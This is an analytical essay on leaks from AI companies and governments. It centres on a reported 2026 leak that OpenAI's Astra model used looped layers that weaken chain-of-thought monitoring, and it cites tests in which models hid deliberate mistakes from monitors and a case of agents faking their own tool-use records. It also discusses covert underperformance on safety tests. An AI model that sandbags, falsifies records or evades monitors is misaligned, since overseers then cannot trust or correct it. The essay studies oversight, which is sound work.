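| Kind of secret | Cases | Documents or the company confirmed the main claim | Public would probably not have learned the main facts officially |
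|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method secrets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability information | 3 | 1 | 0, or 1 if the Axios account of internal tests is right |
| Conduct information | 4 | 2 | 2, or 3 if OpenAI would have kept its exit terms quiet |

The two conduct cases with the best evidence are the exit agreements and Meta's rules. The one confirmed capability case, Mythos, was not a leak. The zeros for weights and methods do not mean that such secrets never leak. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, but that case is a better test of whether leaks cause harm than of what the public learns from them.

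### Conduct and capabilities

On this record, the public has learned more from leaks about how companies behave than about what their models can do. One likely reason is that a company that builds a more powerful model usually wants to tell customers and investors about it, so a capability leak often only reveals what the company would soon have announced. Companies don't have the same commercial reason to disclose a restrictive exit agreement or a break-in.

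Another reason is that leaks can prove a company's conduct more easily than a model's capabilities. A contract or rulebook can establish what a company decided, even for a reader who knows nothing about AI. But a statement that a model threatens humanity proves very little without the tests behind it, which are harder to leak and harder to understand. There are exceptions. The cut in testing time concerned conduct but rested mostly on unnamed sources, and the Mythos draft was a document about capabilities.

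The effects of conduct leaks have also been uneven. OpenAI could easily delete a clause and Meta could easily delete a passage, and both did so quickly. Giving testers several more months would have delayed a product, and there is no sign that OpenAI gave them that time. Leaks seem to bring change fastest when the problem is easy for the company to fix and easy for the public to recognize as wrong.

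The sample is much too small to support a firm rule. The Axios report could reasonably be moved from capabilities to conduct, since its newest facts concerned what staff believed and what the companies were debating, and that would leave only two capability cases. Prominent cases may also be unusual. A fuller list would include internal disputes that never became major news. It would also include many launch dates and product names that leaked early, which would make capability leaks look even less useful.

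Capability leaks have added little to public knowledge, partly because companies released their models within months. That could change if OpenAI and Anthropic start to keep their strongest models for internal use, because they may also stop announcing what those models can do. A leak could then be the only way for the public to learn of a dangerous ability.

### Dangers that never leaked

The table lists only secrets that came out, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many dangers remain hidden. If the four conduct cases were the only serious ones that AI companies had hidden, leaks would be an excellent check, but the table would look the same if there were forty and leaks had missed nine in ten.

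The cases that never leaked probably differ from the ones in the table. OpenAI's exit terms affected the savings of everyone who worked there, so many people had the documents and a personal reason to talk. Only a dozen people might know about a dangerous result in an internal test, and they may disagree about what it means and could reveal secret methods by explaining it. Leaks may therefore seem to teach the public more about companies' conduct than about their models' capabilities partly because conduct is easier to leak, even if the most serious hidden dangers involve capabilities.

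What former employees leave unsaid is also ambiguous. In June 2024, after former employees accused OpenAI of racing recklessly, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised the problem in its title. Former employees who give few details may have seen nothing worse than they describe, or they may be protecting secrets they promised to keep. The public cannot tell which, and a company's denial doesn't help much, because a company with something to hide would also deny it.

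Comparing leaks with an independent source of information would give a rough estimate of how many serious problems remain unknown. Suppose leaks had revealed six serious problems at AI companies and court cases had revealed five, with two problems appearing in both. Leaks would have revealed two of the five problems from court cases, or 40%. If leaks reveal 40% of all serious problems, the six they revealed imply a total of about 15. Leaks and court cases together would have revealed nine, leaving about six unknown.

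Comparing leaks with court cases gives a reliable estimate of hidden problems only if the two are independent, and they usually are not. Lawyers often sue over something they read in the news, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Compilations of past disclosures don't solve this. "The OpenAI Files", which two nonprofit watchdogs published in 2025, combined legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025), but it too could include only what had already reached someone outside the company. Inspectors who examined a random sample of internal records would provide a much better comparison, because their sample would not depend on what an employee had dared to reveal.

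## A leak that was both a warning and a trade secret

Unlike those seven disclosures, a leak in September 2026 exposed a secret method, and its safety warning was about that method. On September 1, two days before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make its reasoning harder to monitor. The technique is called *recurrent depth*, and a model that uses it is a *looped transformer*. The report relied on a person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026).

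### How recurrent depth works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose a token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers using its own learned weights, and the final numbers determine which token comes next. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, the numbers go through the stack once per token.

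A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If *F* is the repeated block of layers and *h* is its input, three loops compute *F*(*F*(*F*(*h*))). Running a block of *k* layers *L* times takes as many sequential steps as running *k* × *L* layers, but needs weights for only *k*. So a 32-layer model looped twice is as deep as an ordinary 64-layer model. Google researchers found in 2025 that such a model can perform nearly as well as an ordinary one with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese explanation of the leak.

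The deeper a model is, the less it has to write down. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps that must happen in order, and the model can do three of them in one pass through its layers. It then has to write down three intermediate results, reading each one back, before it can answer. If it loops through its layers twice, it can do six steps at a time and needs to write down only one result. With four loops, it can answer without writing any down. Real problems do not divide this neatly, but more loops still let a model do more steps without writing them down. Those steps happen as numbers that people cannot read.

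Looping does not by itself remove written reasoning. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a bigger model would have the same effect. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the day after the leak, a looped transformer carries no more hidden information from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. Researchers are much more afraid of "neuralese", in which a model would do nearly all its reasoning in internal numbers, with no limit on length. They saw Astra as a step in that direction.

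### Why written reasoning matters

A model's *chain of thought* is the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, about using this text to oversee AI. They argued that on sufficiently hard tasks, models have to use their chain of thought as working memory. A monitor that reads it can therefore sometimes catch a plan to misbehave before the model acts on it.

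The paper's subtitle called this opportunity "new and fragile". Training could teach models to write innocent-looking text, and new designs could let them reason without text. The paper recommended that developers measure *monitorability*, which is how far a model's written reasoning lets people detect what it is doing and why. It also recommended that they publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. The paper also cited the research on recurrent depth that The Information linked to Astra.

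Only weeks before the leak, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He said his team depended heavily on the agents' chains of thought, their written reasoning, to work out what had happened. The agents had faked some records of their own tool use. Greenblatt feared that agents able to do much more reasoning without writing it down could invent an elaborate false story and leave no signs of it in their text.

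Companies can also monitor a model's actions. Mowshowitz expects this to catch most of the very destructive ones, because a model has to act to cause damage. But actions reveal much less about whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, or behaving well only because it suspects it is being tested.

### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

The first reactions assumed the worst. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The redline was a shared expectation among researchers, not a law. Greenblatt wrote that the development might be the worst for AI safety so far. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, was more careful. *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra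 Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* (it-daily) reports that he did not know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor, but feared what would happen if OpenAI pushed the technique further.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI had released GPT-4 in 2023, and few people considered its depth dangerous. Some critics changed their minds at once. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had said the report was very bad if true, but called the clarification "great news".

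Greenblatt welcomed the figure but pointed out that a looped model could have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He wanted to know whether Astra would perform much better with more loops after little or no extra training, and whether its design made it natural to go much deeper next time.

Published research suggests that such a dial is possible but may not be useful. The Information linked Astra to a model by Geiping and colleagues, which was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 in testing. That model had only 3.5 billion parameters (learned numbers). Of two later looped models, Ouro used four loops and Loopie, the largest so far at 20 billion parameters, used two. These figures come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. The essay's own guess is that Astra uses three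 or four loops. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the limits found in small models apply to one of Astra's size.

Pachocki's complaint about confused reporting was only partly fair to The Information. Its article said that the loss of visible reasoning "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra" and that OpenAI was limiting the technique. Other coverage was less careful, including the headline of Chivers (2026), *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. But the leak did lack the most important number, the depth, so readers could not tell whether the model looped three times or three hundred.

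OpenAI's position was also hard to follow. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company disputed The Information's account. Yet Kahn reported that OpenAI's researchers defended Astra by saying they had limited its use of the looped design, which effectively confirmed that Astra used one.

### What OpenAI disclosed at release

OpenAI published its own article about Astra's safety on the day of the leak, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described extra chain-of-thought monitoring and promised to publish its alignment tests at launch, but did not mention that monitorability had fallen. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed the fall among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

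OpenAI had almost certainly already planned to disclose the decline, although the order of events could suggest that the leak forced it to. In March, it had announced that it would report monitorability in the system cards (safety reports) of future frontier models, according to Blockchain News (2026). The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also came from many experiments, some by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. OpenAI could not have arranged them all in two days. Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he had spent weeks investigating one of the changes.

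The system card's section on training describes how OpenAI filtered data and taught the model to reason, but not the looped design. Pachocki did not promise more details about the architecture until after the leak. So the public probably learned of recurrent depth and Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth because of the leak, but would have learned of the decline in monitorability without it.

The decline itself was large. The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor:

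| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| How often the model obeys instructions about what its written reasoning should look like (UK tests) | 48% | 93% |
| How often a monitor that reads only the reasoning catches deliberate mistakes on a knowledge test, when the model has orders to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

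The first two results are worrying because a model that needs to write less, and can control what it writes, has more ways to conceal a plan. But they measure abilities, and the UK institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It also warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. In the third test, OpenAI had told the model to cheat. Korbak wrote that monitors that see both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's do, still work reliably. When testers gave Astra secret maths problems that required long reasoning, such a monitor always noticed.

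OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly in its safety tests. Mowshowitz adds that some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol comes from monitoring Astra's reasoning. If the reasoning reveals less, finding fewer signs of misbehaviour in it is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

### Did the leak identify the right cause?

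OpenAI's researchers disagreed that recurrent depth explained the results published two days after The Information's story, though a reader of the story could easily have concluded that it did. Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He had found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Across several generations of models, that control was also strongly correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning.

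Mowshowitz doubted that general progress explained everything, and thought recurrent depth contributed at least a little. Based on the trend in earlier models, he would have expected Astra to solve maths problems of about five to nine minutes without written reasoning, far short of 30.9 minutes.

A rough calculation shows why Pachocki's figure does not settle the matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites earlier experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem a model could solve without writing. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply that length by about six. Sol's 3.6 minutes would become about 22, which is most of the way to Astra's result. However, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and according to the essay, the experiments had several confounders. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, so outsiders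 do not know whether it is deeper than Sol, or by how much.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed a combination of factors in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And they increasingly mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. These factors would affect ordinary models as well as looped ones, but they do not rule out that looping contributes too. The explanation also rests on Pachocki's word, without an experiment that separates the causes.

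The UK institute's tests in OpenAI's system card are more independent, but their results are mixed. OpenAI's models were already getting better at maths without written reasoning before Astra, which suggests a general cause, but Astra improved far more than that trend. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Mythos-class models usually control their written reasoning better than its less capable Opus-class models. This also suggests that control grows with general ability, although outsiders do not know which of these models use loops.

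The leaked warning that monitorability was in danger was therefore correct, and Korbak agreed that OpenAI had no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought. But the leak may have drawn attention to a minor cause, which could have led to a poor remedy. Larger ordinary models would still have become harder to monitor even if every company had promised to avoid recurrent depth. The leak was more useful as a warning about the future, because a company that greatly increased the number of loops might destroy monitorability much faster than general progress would.

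### What rivals could have learned

The idea of looping layers was already public. Academic researchers had studied looped transformers since 2023, and Geiping and colleagues had published their version in 2025. 凤凰网's explanation appeared within two days of the leak and drew on published papers.

Rivals learned from the leak that OpenAI had found the technique worth using in its best model, which makes the leak an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. A laboratory with twenty promising ideas may have enough computing power to test only three at full size, and after the leak it knew which one to test first.

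Rivals could gain considerably from copying the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces an estimate that running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a model with 10 trillion parameters would perform like one with 13.8 trillion. But rivals would still have to work out which layers to repeat, how many times, and how to keep the training stable. The article's actual effect is hard to measure because any company that changed its plans in response would have had little reason to announce it.

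Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had objected to the Right to Warn letter in 2024, refused to confirm or deny the report. He argued that publishing the methods of frontier models helps their capabilities spread, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify it. The Astra leak had a stronger case for meeting that standard than most leaks of methods would, because the technique affected one of the main ways of overseeing AI. It also revealed less than most, since much of the research was already public.

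### An agreement between companies

The leak may have done more harm by changing what companies believed about each other. Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, deny being the source. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, they write that the article undermined their work on cross-company limits on unmonitorable designs. Balesni had been coordinating that work, and the three say senior people at OpenAI supported it.

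They had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the leak, but their claim is plausible. Suppose two companies would both prefer to keep their models monitorable, but neither wants to be the only one that gives up a cheaper and better design. Each will hold back only while it trusts the other to do so. If one reads that the other has switched to hidden reasoning, it has a reason to follow, even if the report is exaggerated. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, said that a race caused by such a false belief would be "incredibly stupid".

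The leak also helped the case for limits. Within days, Wang, Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo publicly called for an industry-wide standard. Pachocki's reply gave negotiators something they could measure, since companies could agree on a maximum depth. An agreement that collapses when one company learns what another is building was not very secure to begin with, and any lasting agreement would need a way for the companies to check each other's claims.

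In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned. But it did not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot hold it to that promise.

### Which facts the public needed

The Astra story contained several facts that a source or a reporter could have separated.

| Fact | Did the public need it? | What a rival could do with it |
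|---|---|---|
| How far monitorability had fallen | Yes | Very little |
| How much hidden computation Astra does compared with earlier models | Yes, at least roughly | Estimate how far OpenAI had changed its design |
| Whether OpenAI could easily increase it | Yes | Guess at a looped design |
| What limit OpenAI had set, and who could change it | Yes | Very little |
| The technique's name and the research behind it | Only to check the other claims | Choose which published idea to test first |
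| The number of loops, the layers involved and the training recipe | No | Copy the technique faster |

The fifth row is the difficult one. Legislators did not need to know the term "recurrent depth" to ask OpenAI how much of Astra's reasoning it could still read. But the term let independent researchers compare the leak with published work, and some correctly concluded from that work that the first reactions were too pessimistic. If the source had said only that Astra did more of its reasoning in a form people couldn't read, people might have been more alarmed, and for longer.

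Leaving out the name would also have protected OpenAI less than it seems. The 2025 position paper had already warned about designs that reason without text, so a competent rival who heard that OpenAI had adopted one could have guessed fairly quickly that it used looping. A source who could only go to a reporter could therefore have kept secret how to build the design, but probably not the idea behind it. An evaluator with confidential access to the model could have checked all six facts without telling rivals any of them.

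## Whether leaks have spread dangerous information

The Astra leak may have shown OpenAI's rivals which published idea to test first, but nobody has shown that any of them acted on it. Many other claims about the harm of leaks also remain unproven. An official or executive predicts damage when the secret comes out, and few people check years later whether it happened. Claims about government leaks are easier to check, because some of the leaks are decades old and officials have since declassified many of the documents.

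### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971, the New York Times began to publish a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The government asked the courts to stop the Times and the Washington Post from publishing it. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued before the Supreme Court that eleven items in the papers would cause "great and irreparable harm" to national security. The justices ruled against the government by six to three, but two of the six, Potter Stewart and Byron White, also expected real damage, according to Prados (2011) in *The Pentagon Papers*.

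In 1989, Griswold took back his warning in the Washington Post, writing that he had found no sign that the papers' release had endangered the country. He also wrote that officials classified documents mainly to avoid embarrassment. He made an exception for the details of weapons systems.

Griswold relied on what he had seen and heard. The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* offers a more systematic check by comparing each of the eleven items with the documents behind it. Griswold had warned that exposing four volumes on peace negotiations would offend allies and disrupt diplomacy, but Ellsberg never leaked those volumes because he feared giving the Nixon administration an excuse to halt the talks. The "continuing military plans" in Griswold's brief were 1961 plans to send troops into Laos, which US law prohibited by 1971. Censors cut a footnote about Soviet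 weapons from one page of the government's own edition of the papers but left the same footnote on another page.

Some of the alarm arose because the government told the courts that it did not know exactly which volumes had leaked, so the judges assumed that all of them had. An AI company with good access logs would be less likely to overestimate how much had leaked.

### Manning's disclosures

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of military and diplomatic records. That July, WikiLeaks published tens of thousands of reports from the war in Afghanistan, some of which named Afghans who had helped American forces. Defense Secretary Robert Gates called the battlefield consequences "potentially severe and dangerous." Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's highest-ranking officer, said that WikiLeaks and its source might already have blood on their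 hands. When a reporter asked whether anyone had died, Mullen talked about the potential risk to lives, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's transcript, *DOD News Briefing with Secretary Gates and Adm. Mullen* (2010).

Gates was much calmer in November, when WikiLeaks began to publish diplomatic cables. At a briefing that the U.S. Department of Defense also transcribed, he called descriptions of a foreign policy meltdown "fairly significantly overwrought" and expected the consequences to be "fairly modest." He reasoned that other governments deal with the United States because they need or fear it, not because they trust it to keep secrets. His assessment was also a forecast, made in the week of the release, and it concerned foreign policy rather than the safety of Afghan informants, though it is sometimes taken as a verdict on Manning's disclosures as a whole.

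Better evidence came in 2024, when Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring with Manning. The Star's *US calls Julian Assange actions dangerous even as judge notes no victims* (2024) reports that Judge Ramona Manglona noted the government had identified no personal victim. She said she could "surmise" from this that the disclosures had caused no known physical injury, and that she would have been less willing to accept the plea deal soon after the release, when that was not yet known (The Courier). This was an inference rather than a ruling after a trial, but prosecutors had had fourteen years and a strong motive to find a victim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced* still said that Assange had known the disclosures would cause harm.

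A count of known injuries also omits less visible harm. It would not include an Afghan who stopped talking to American soldiers after seeing a neighbour's name online. The military's response had drawbacks too. Since the 1991 Gulf War, commanders had given front-line troops much wider access to intelligence because soldiers had complained of getting too little. After the leaks, Gates disabled the equipment for copying files to discs, required two people for transfers out of classified systems, and planned to limit access by role. Some of these measures hardly affected soldiers, but limits on access could keep useful intelligence from them.

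### Snowden's disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began to report on documents that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, had taken. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) calls the leak the "largest and most damaging" public release of secrets in the history of US intelligence. It also finds that most of the documents had nothing to do with programmes that affected individual privacy. The committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that Snowden took 1.5 million documents, far more than newspapers published.

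The public cannot check much of the committee's case. The committee first released only a three-page summary and kept the full 36 pages classified. A critic writing in Common Dreams (2016) called the result "aggressively dishonest." The version released in December was redacted.

The benefits are easier to document. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorized, and Congress then passed a law to end it. The Federation of American Scientists criticized the House committee for responding to the leak mainly with stricter checks on personnel, without asking why its own oversight had not addressed the public's concerns.

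Documents about the phone records programme were only a small part of what Snowden took, so the committee could still be right about the damage even though the leak led to these reforms. This also suggests that a much smaller leak could have achieved much of the same reform with less risk.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Manning and Snowden did not publish instructions for building a powerful weapon. The closest precedent for publishing a dangerous AI method is an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, which The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine, planned to publish in 1979. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had never had access to secret weapons documents. He visited weapons plants with the government's permission, interviewed employees and compared encyclopedia articles, including two by physicists who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Morland wanted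 to show that nuclear secrecy protected a bad policy from criticism more than it protected the country.

American law treated what he worked out as secret anyway. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information *born secret* because the restriction applies from the moment the information exists, without an official having to classify it. The rule applies even when a private citizen works out the information in a library.

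In February 1979, the magazine sent the Department of Energy a draft and asked it to check the technical details. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages, but the editors decided to publish the article unchanged. The government sued on March 8. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication the next day, and on March 26 he issued an injunction that lasted until the case ended.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." As an example of a blind alley, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, a mistake that no other nuclear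 physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers because those papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific law had banned their publication. He also saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

His main argument rested on what he called the "disparity of risk." A later court or legislature could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could if he wrongly allowed publication and a nuclear war followed. This is a good reason for extra caution, but it doesn't settle how likely the disaster must be before a judge may block publication. A judge who considered only the size of the worst outcome could suppress almost any article about a sufficiently destructive technology.

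### How much was already public

Two weapons physicists argued about the article in private letters, which Morland (2002) later published in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Ray Kidder, who designed weapons at the Livermore laboratory, thought the central idea had been public since 1976. That year the Soviet physicist L. I. Rudakov told American scientists about a technique that the United States treated as secret, and the trade magazine Laser Focus described it. A Japanese laboratory's 1977 report cited Rudakov's paper and, according to Kidder, showed that its scientists fully understood the principle. They were working on fusion energy, not weapons. This is a documented case of a secret method spreading abroad through talks and the press, although Rudakov's disclosure was not a leak from the American programme. There is no equally well documented case in AI.

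Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate whose affidavit had helped persuade Warren, replied that the fragments were harmless until someone combined them. Laser Focus had not mentioned bombs, and an article in Science had mentioned them only vaguely. A foreign scientist would have to read both and be "very astute" to make the connection. Bethe pointed out that France had needed ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb despite having excellent physicists. He feared countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the main idea by themselves, rather than Japan or West Germany, which had decided against nuclear weapons. Kidder thought that the last letter, a cryptic handwritten note, conceded his point.

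Bethe's argument also applies to AI methods. A rival may have read the forty papers that contain every part of a training recipe and still not know which parts belong together. Leaking that information can be harmful even if every part was already public.

Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified them by mistake, and they had been there for several years. In June, Warren (1979) refused to lift the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, reasoning that an official error did not put a secret in the public domain. But he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had already obtained the information.

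### Why the case collapsed

The lawsuit spread some of the secret. Scientists at the government's Argonne laboratory complained that officials' affidavits had implicitly confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right, a fact nobody could have deduced from public sources. A student newspaper in Berkeley printed the scientists' letter. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own version of the design in a letter to a senator. The Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, published Hansen's letter on September 16.

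The Justice Department dropped its efforts to suppress the articles a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The Progressive published Morland's article in November. The case is a weak legal precedent because no higher court decided whether the government could ban publication of an idea that a private citizen had worked out alone. It is a stronger practical precedent because, even with the law and most of the press on its side, the government delayed the article by only about six months.

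The predicted spread of hydrogen bombs has not visibly happened. Morland (1999), in *The Holocaust Bomb*, which he later revised, counted the same five acknowledged hydrogen bomb powers 24 years after the case. He was defending his own article, and the count is open to dispute. India said in 1998 that it had tested a thermonuclear device, though many experts doubted it, and North Korea said in 2017 that it had tested one. No public evidence connects either programme to *The Progressive*, but a weapons programme that had benefited from the article would be unlikely to disclose it.

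### LLaMA's weights

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone put the weights online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones on people's own computers.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that people could misuse LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Their concern was reasonable, since anyone with the weights can retrain a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

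Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, hobbyists and small developers had the smaller versions running on laptops and had trained others to follow instructions. In an internal memo that also leaked that May, a Google researcher credited the LLaMA leak with giving open-source developers their first highly capable model, and warned that they were catching up with Google. This was a commercial harm for a competitor, though many developers saw it as a benefit.

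Nobody has publicly traced a major attack to the leaked LLaMA weights. This is only weak evidence that they did no harm, because nobody can tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. The leak's effects became almost impossible to isolate after July 2023, when Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download and criminals no longer needed the leaked one. That release suggests that Meta's leaders did not consider the misuse of LLaMA serious enough to withhold its successor.

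### Claude Code's source code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, Fortune reported. Anthropic had included a file meant for internal debugging in a routine software update, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). At 4:23 that morning, an intern at another company posted a link to the code on X. Within hours, others had copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub, and thousands of developers were studying it.

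VentureBeat called the exposure a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property." International Business Times UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) described a race to replicate the tool and reported that the code was still online after Anthropic had tried to remove it. Anthropic did lose control of the code, but that doesn't show that it lost business, and there is no public estimate of any lost sales.

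Competitors could learn from the exposed code how Anthropic instructs a model, connects it to programming tools and manages long tasks. They could then build a similar tool around their own models. The exposure did not give them the Claude models, which do the reasoning, because it did not include the weights. Attackers could also search the code for flaws, although Anthropic could fix those in later versions.

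### What a company can still do after a disclosure

A company cannot undo a leak, but it can sometimes limit the harm. It has the fewest options after a model's weights leak. If a customer misuses a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can close the account or improve the safeguards, but it cannot do either for a copy running on someone else's computer.

A ready-made hacking tool can cause harm quickly once it is published. In April 2017, an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. The following month, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used one of them to spread WannaCry, software that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many organizations had not installed it. The public still does not know how the group got the tools,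 so they may have been stolen rather than leaked. The attackers did not have to spend years building a tool from a description, and the same would be true of people who stole the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

A leaked method takes further work to use, and a rival might have found it anyway, so the harm is mainly the time it saves the rival. That can be a few months if several laboratories are already testing the idea, or years if nobody else has considered it. If the method makes models harder to control, the company it leaked from also cannot stop others from using it.

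After a leak about its conduct, a company can usually change the conduct. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week of Vox exposing them, which helped former employees. But the Afghan war reports show that records of conduct can be unsafe to publish. They described how the war was going, which the public had good reason to know, but they also named people whom the Taliban might kill. An AI company's incident report could name a worker who raised an alarm, or describe a flaw in a safeguard that engineers have not yet fixed. A reporter can remove the name and wait for the repair. Removing details does much less to make model weights safe to publish, because an attacker wants the weights themselves.

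### Harm that would stay hidden

Most damage reports are secret, so the public record can understate or overstate the harm from leaks. A government may know that a source died or that an enemy changed a code, but be unable to prove it without revealing more. The agencies that write these reports also have reasons to exaggerate, and outsiders cannot correct them. Griswold's list of eleven items was secret in 1971, so the public could not see how weak some of them were.

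Harm from leaked methods is also hard to trace. Unlike Linwei Ding's uploads, a laboratory's decision to try a technique it read about in a newspaper leaves no trail for investigators. Proving that a leak helped would require the laboratory's internal records, and probably a good estimate of when it would have found the technique on its own.

The AI cases are also a poor guide to the future, because the models involved were much weaker. The LLaMA leak apparently had mild consequences, but even the largest version of LLaMA could not find and exploit serious software flaws by itself, though it could write a convincing scam email. If the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview leaked, criminals could use it before most organizations had repaired their software.

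Better models could also make leaked methods more dangerous. Warren and Bethe both assumed that a country would need skilled scientists to use an idea. In 2023, a laboratory would likewise have needed skilled engineers to turn a two-page description of a training technique into working code. AI agents can now do much of that work, although the laboratory would still need the chips.

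## What studies of government secrecy and leaks show

Erwin Griswold based his view that officials classify documents mainly to avoid embarrassment on his own experience. A national commission, government inspectors and an appeals panel have since examined more systematically how much the United States keeps secret without good reason. Scholars have also asked why presidents condemn leaks but seldom prosecute them. Nobody has studied AI companies' secrecy nearly as closely, so the government's record is a useful guide, although companies differ from governments in important ways.

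### How the United States classifies information

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, which the White House's *21st Century Government* reproduces, has set the rules since 2009. Only the president, the vice president and specially authorized officials may decide that a new piece of information is secret, a step called *original classification*. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security, and chooses one of three levels:

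- *Confidential*, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage.
- *Secret*, if the damage would be serious.
- *Top Secret*, if the damage would be exceptionally grave.

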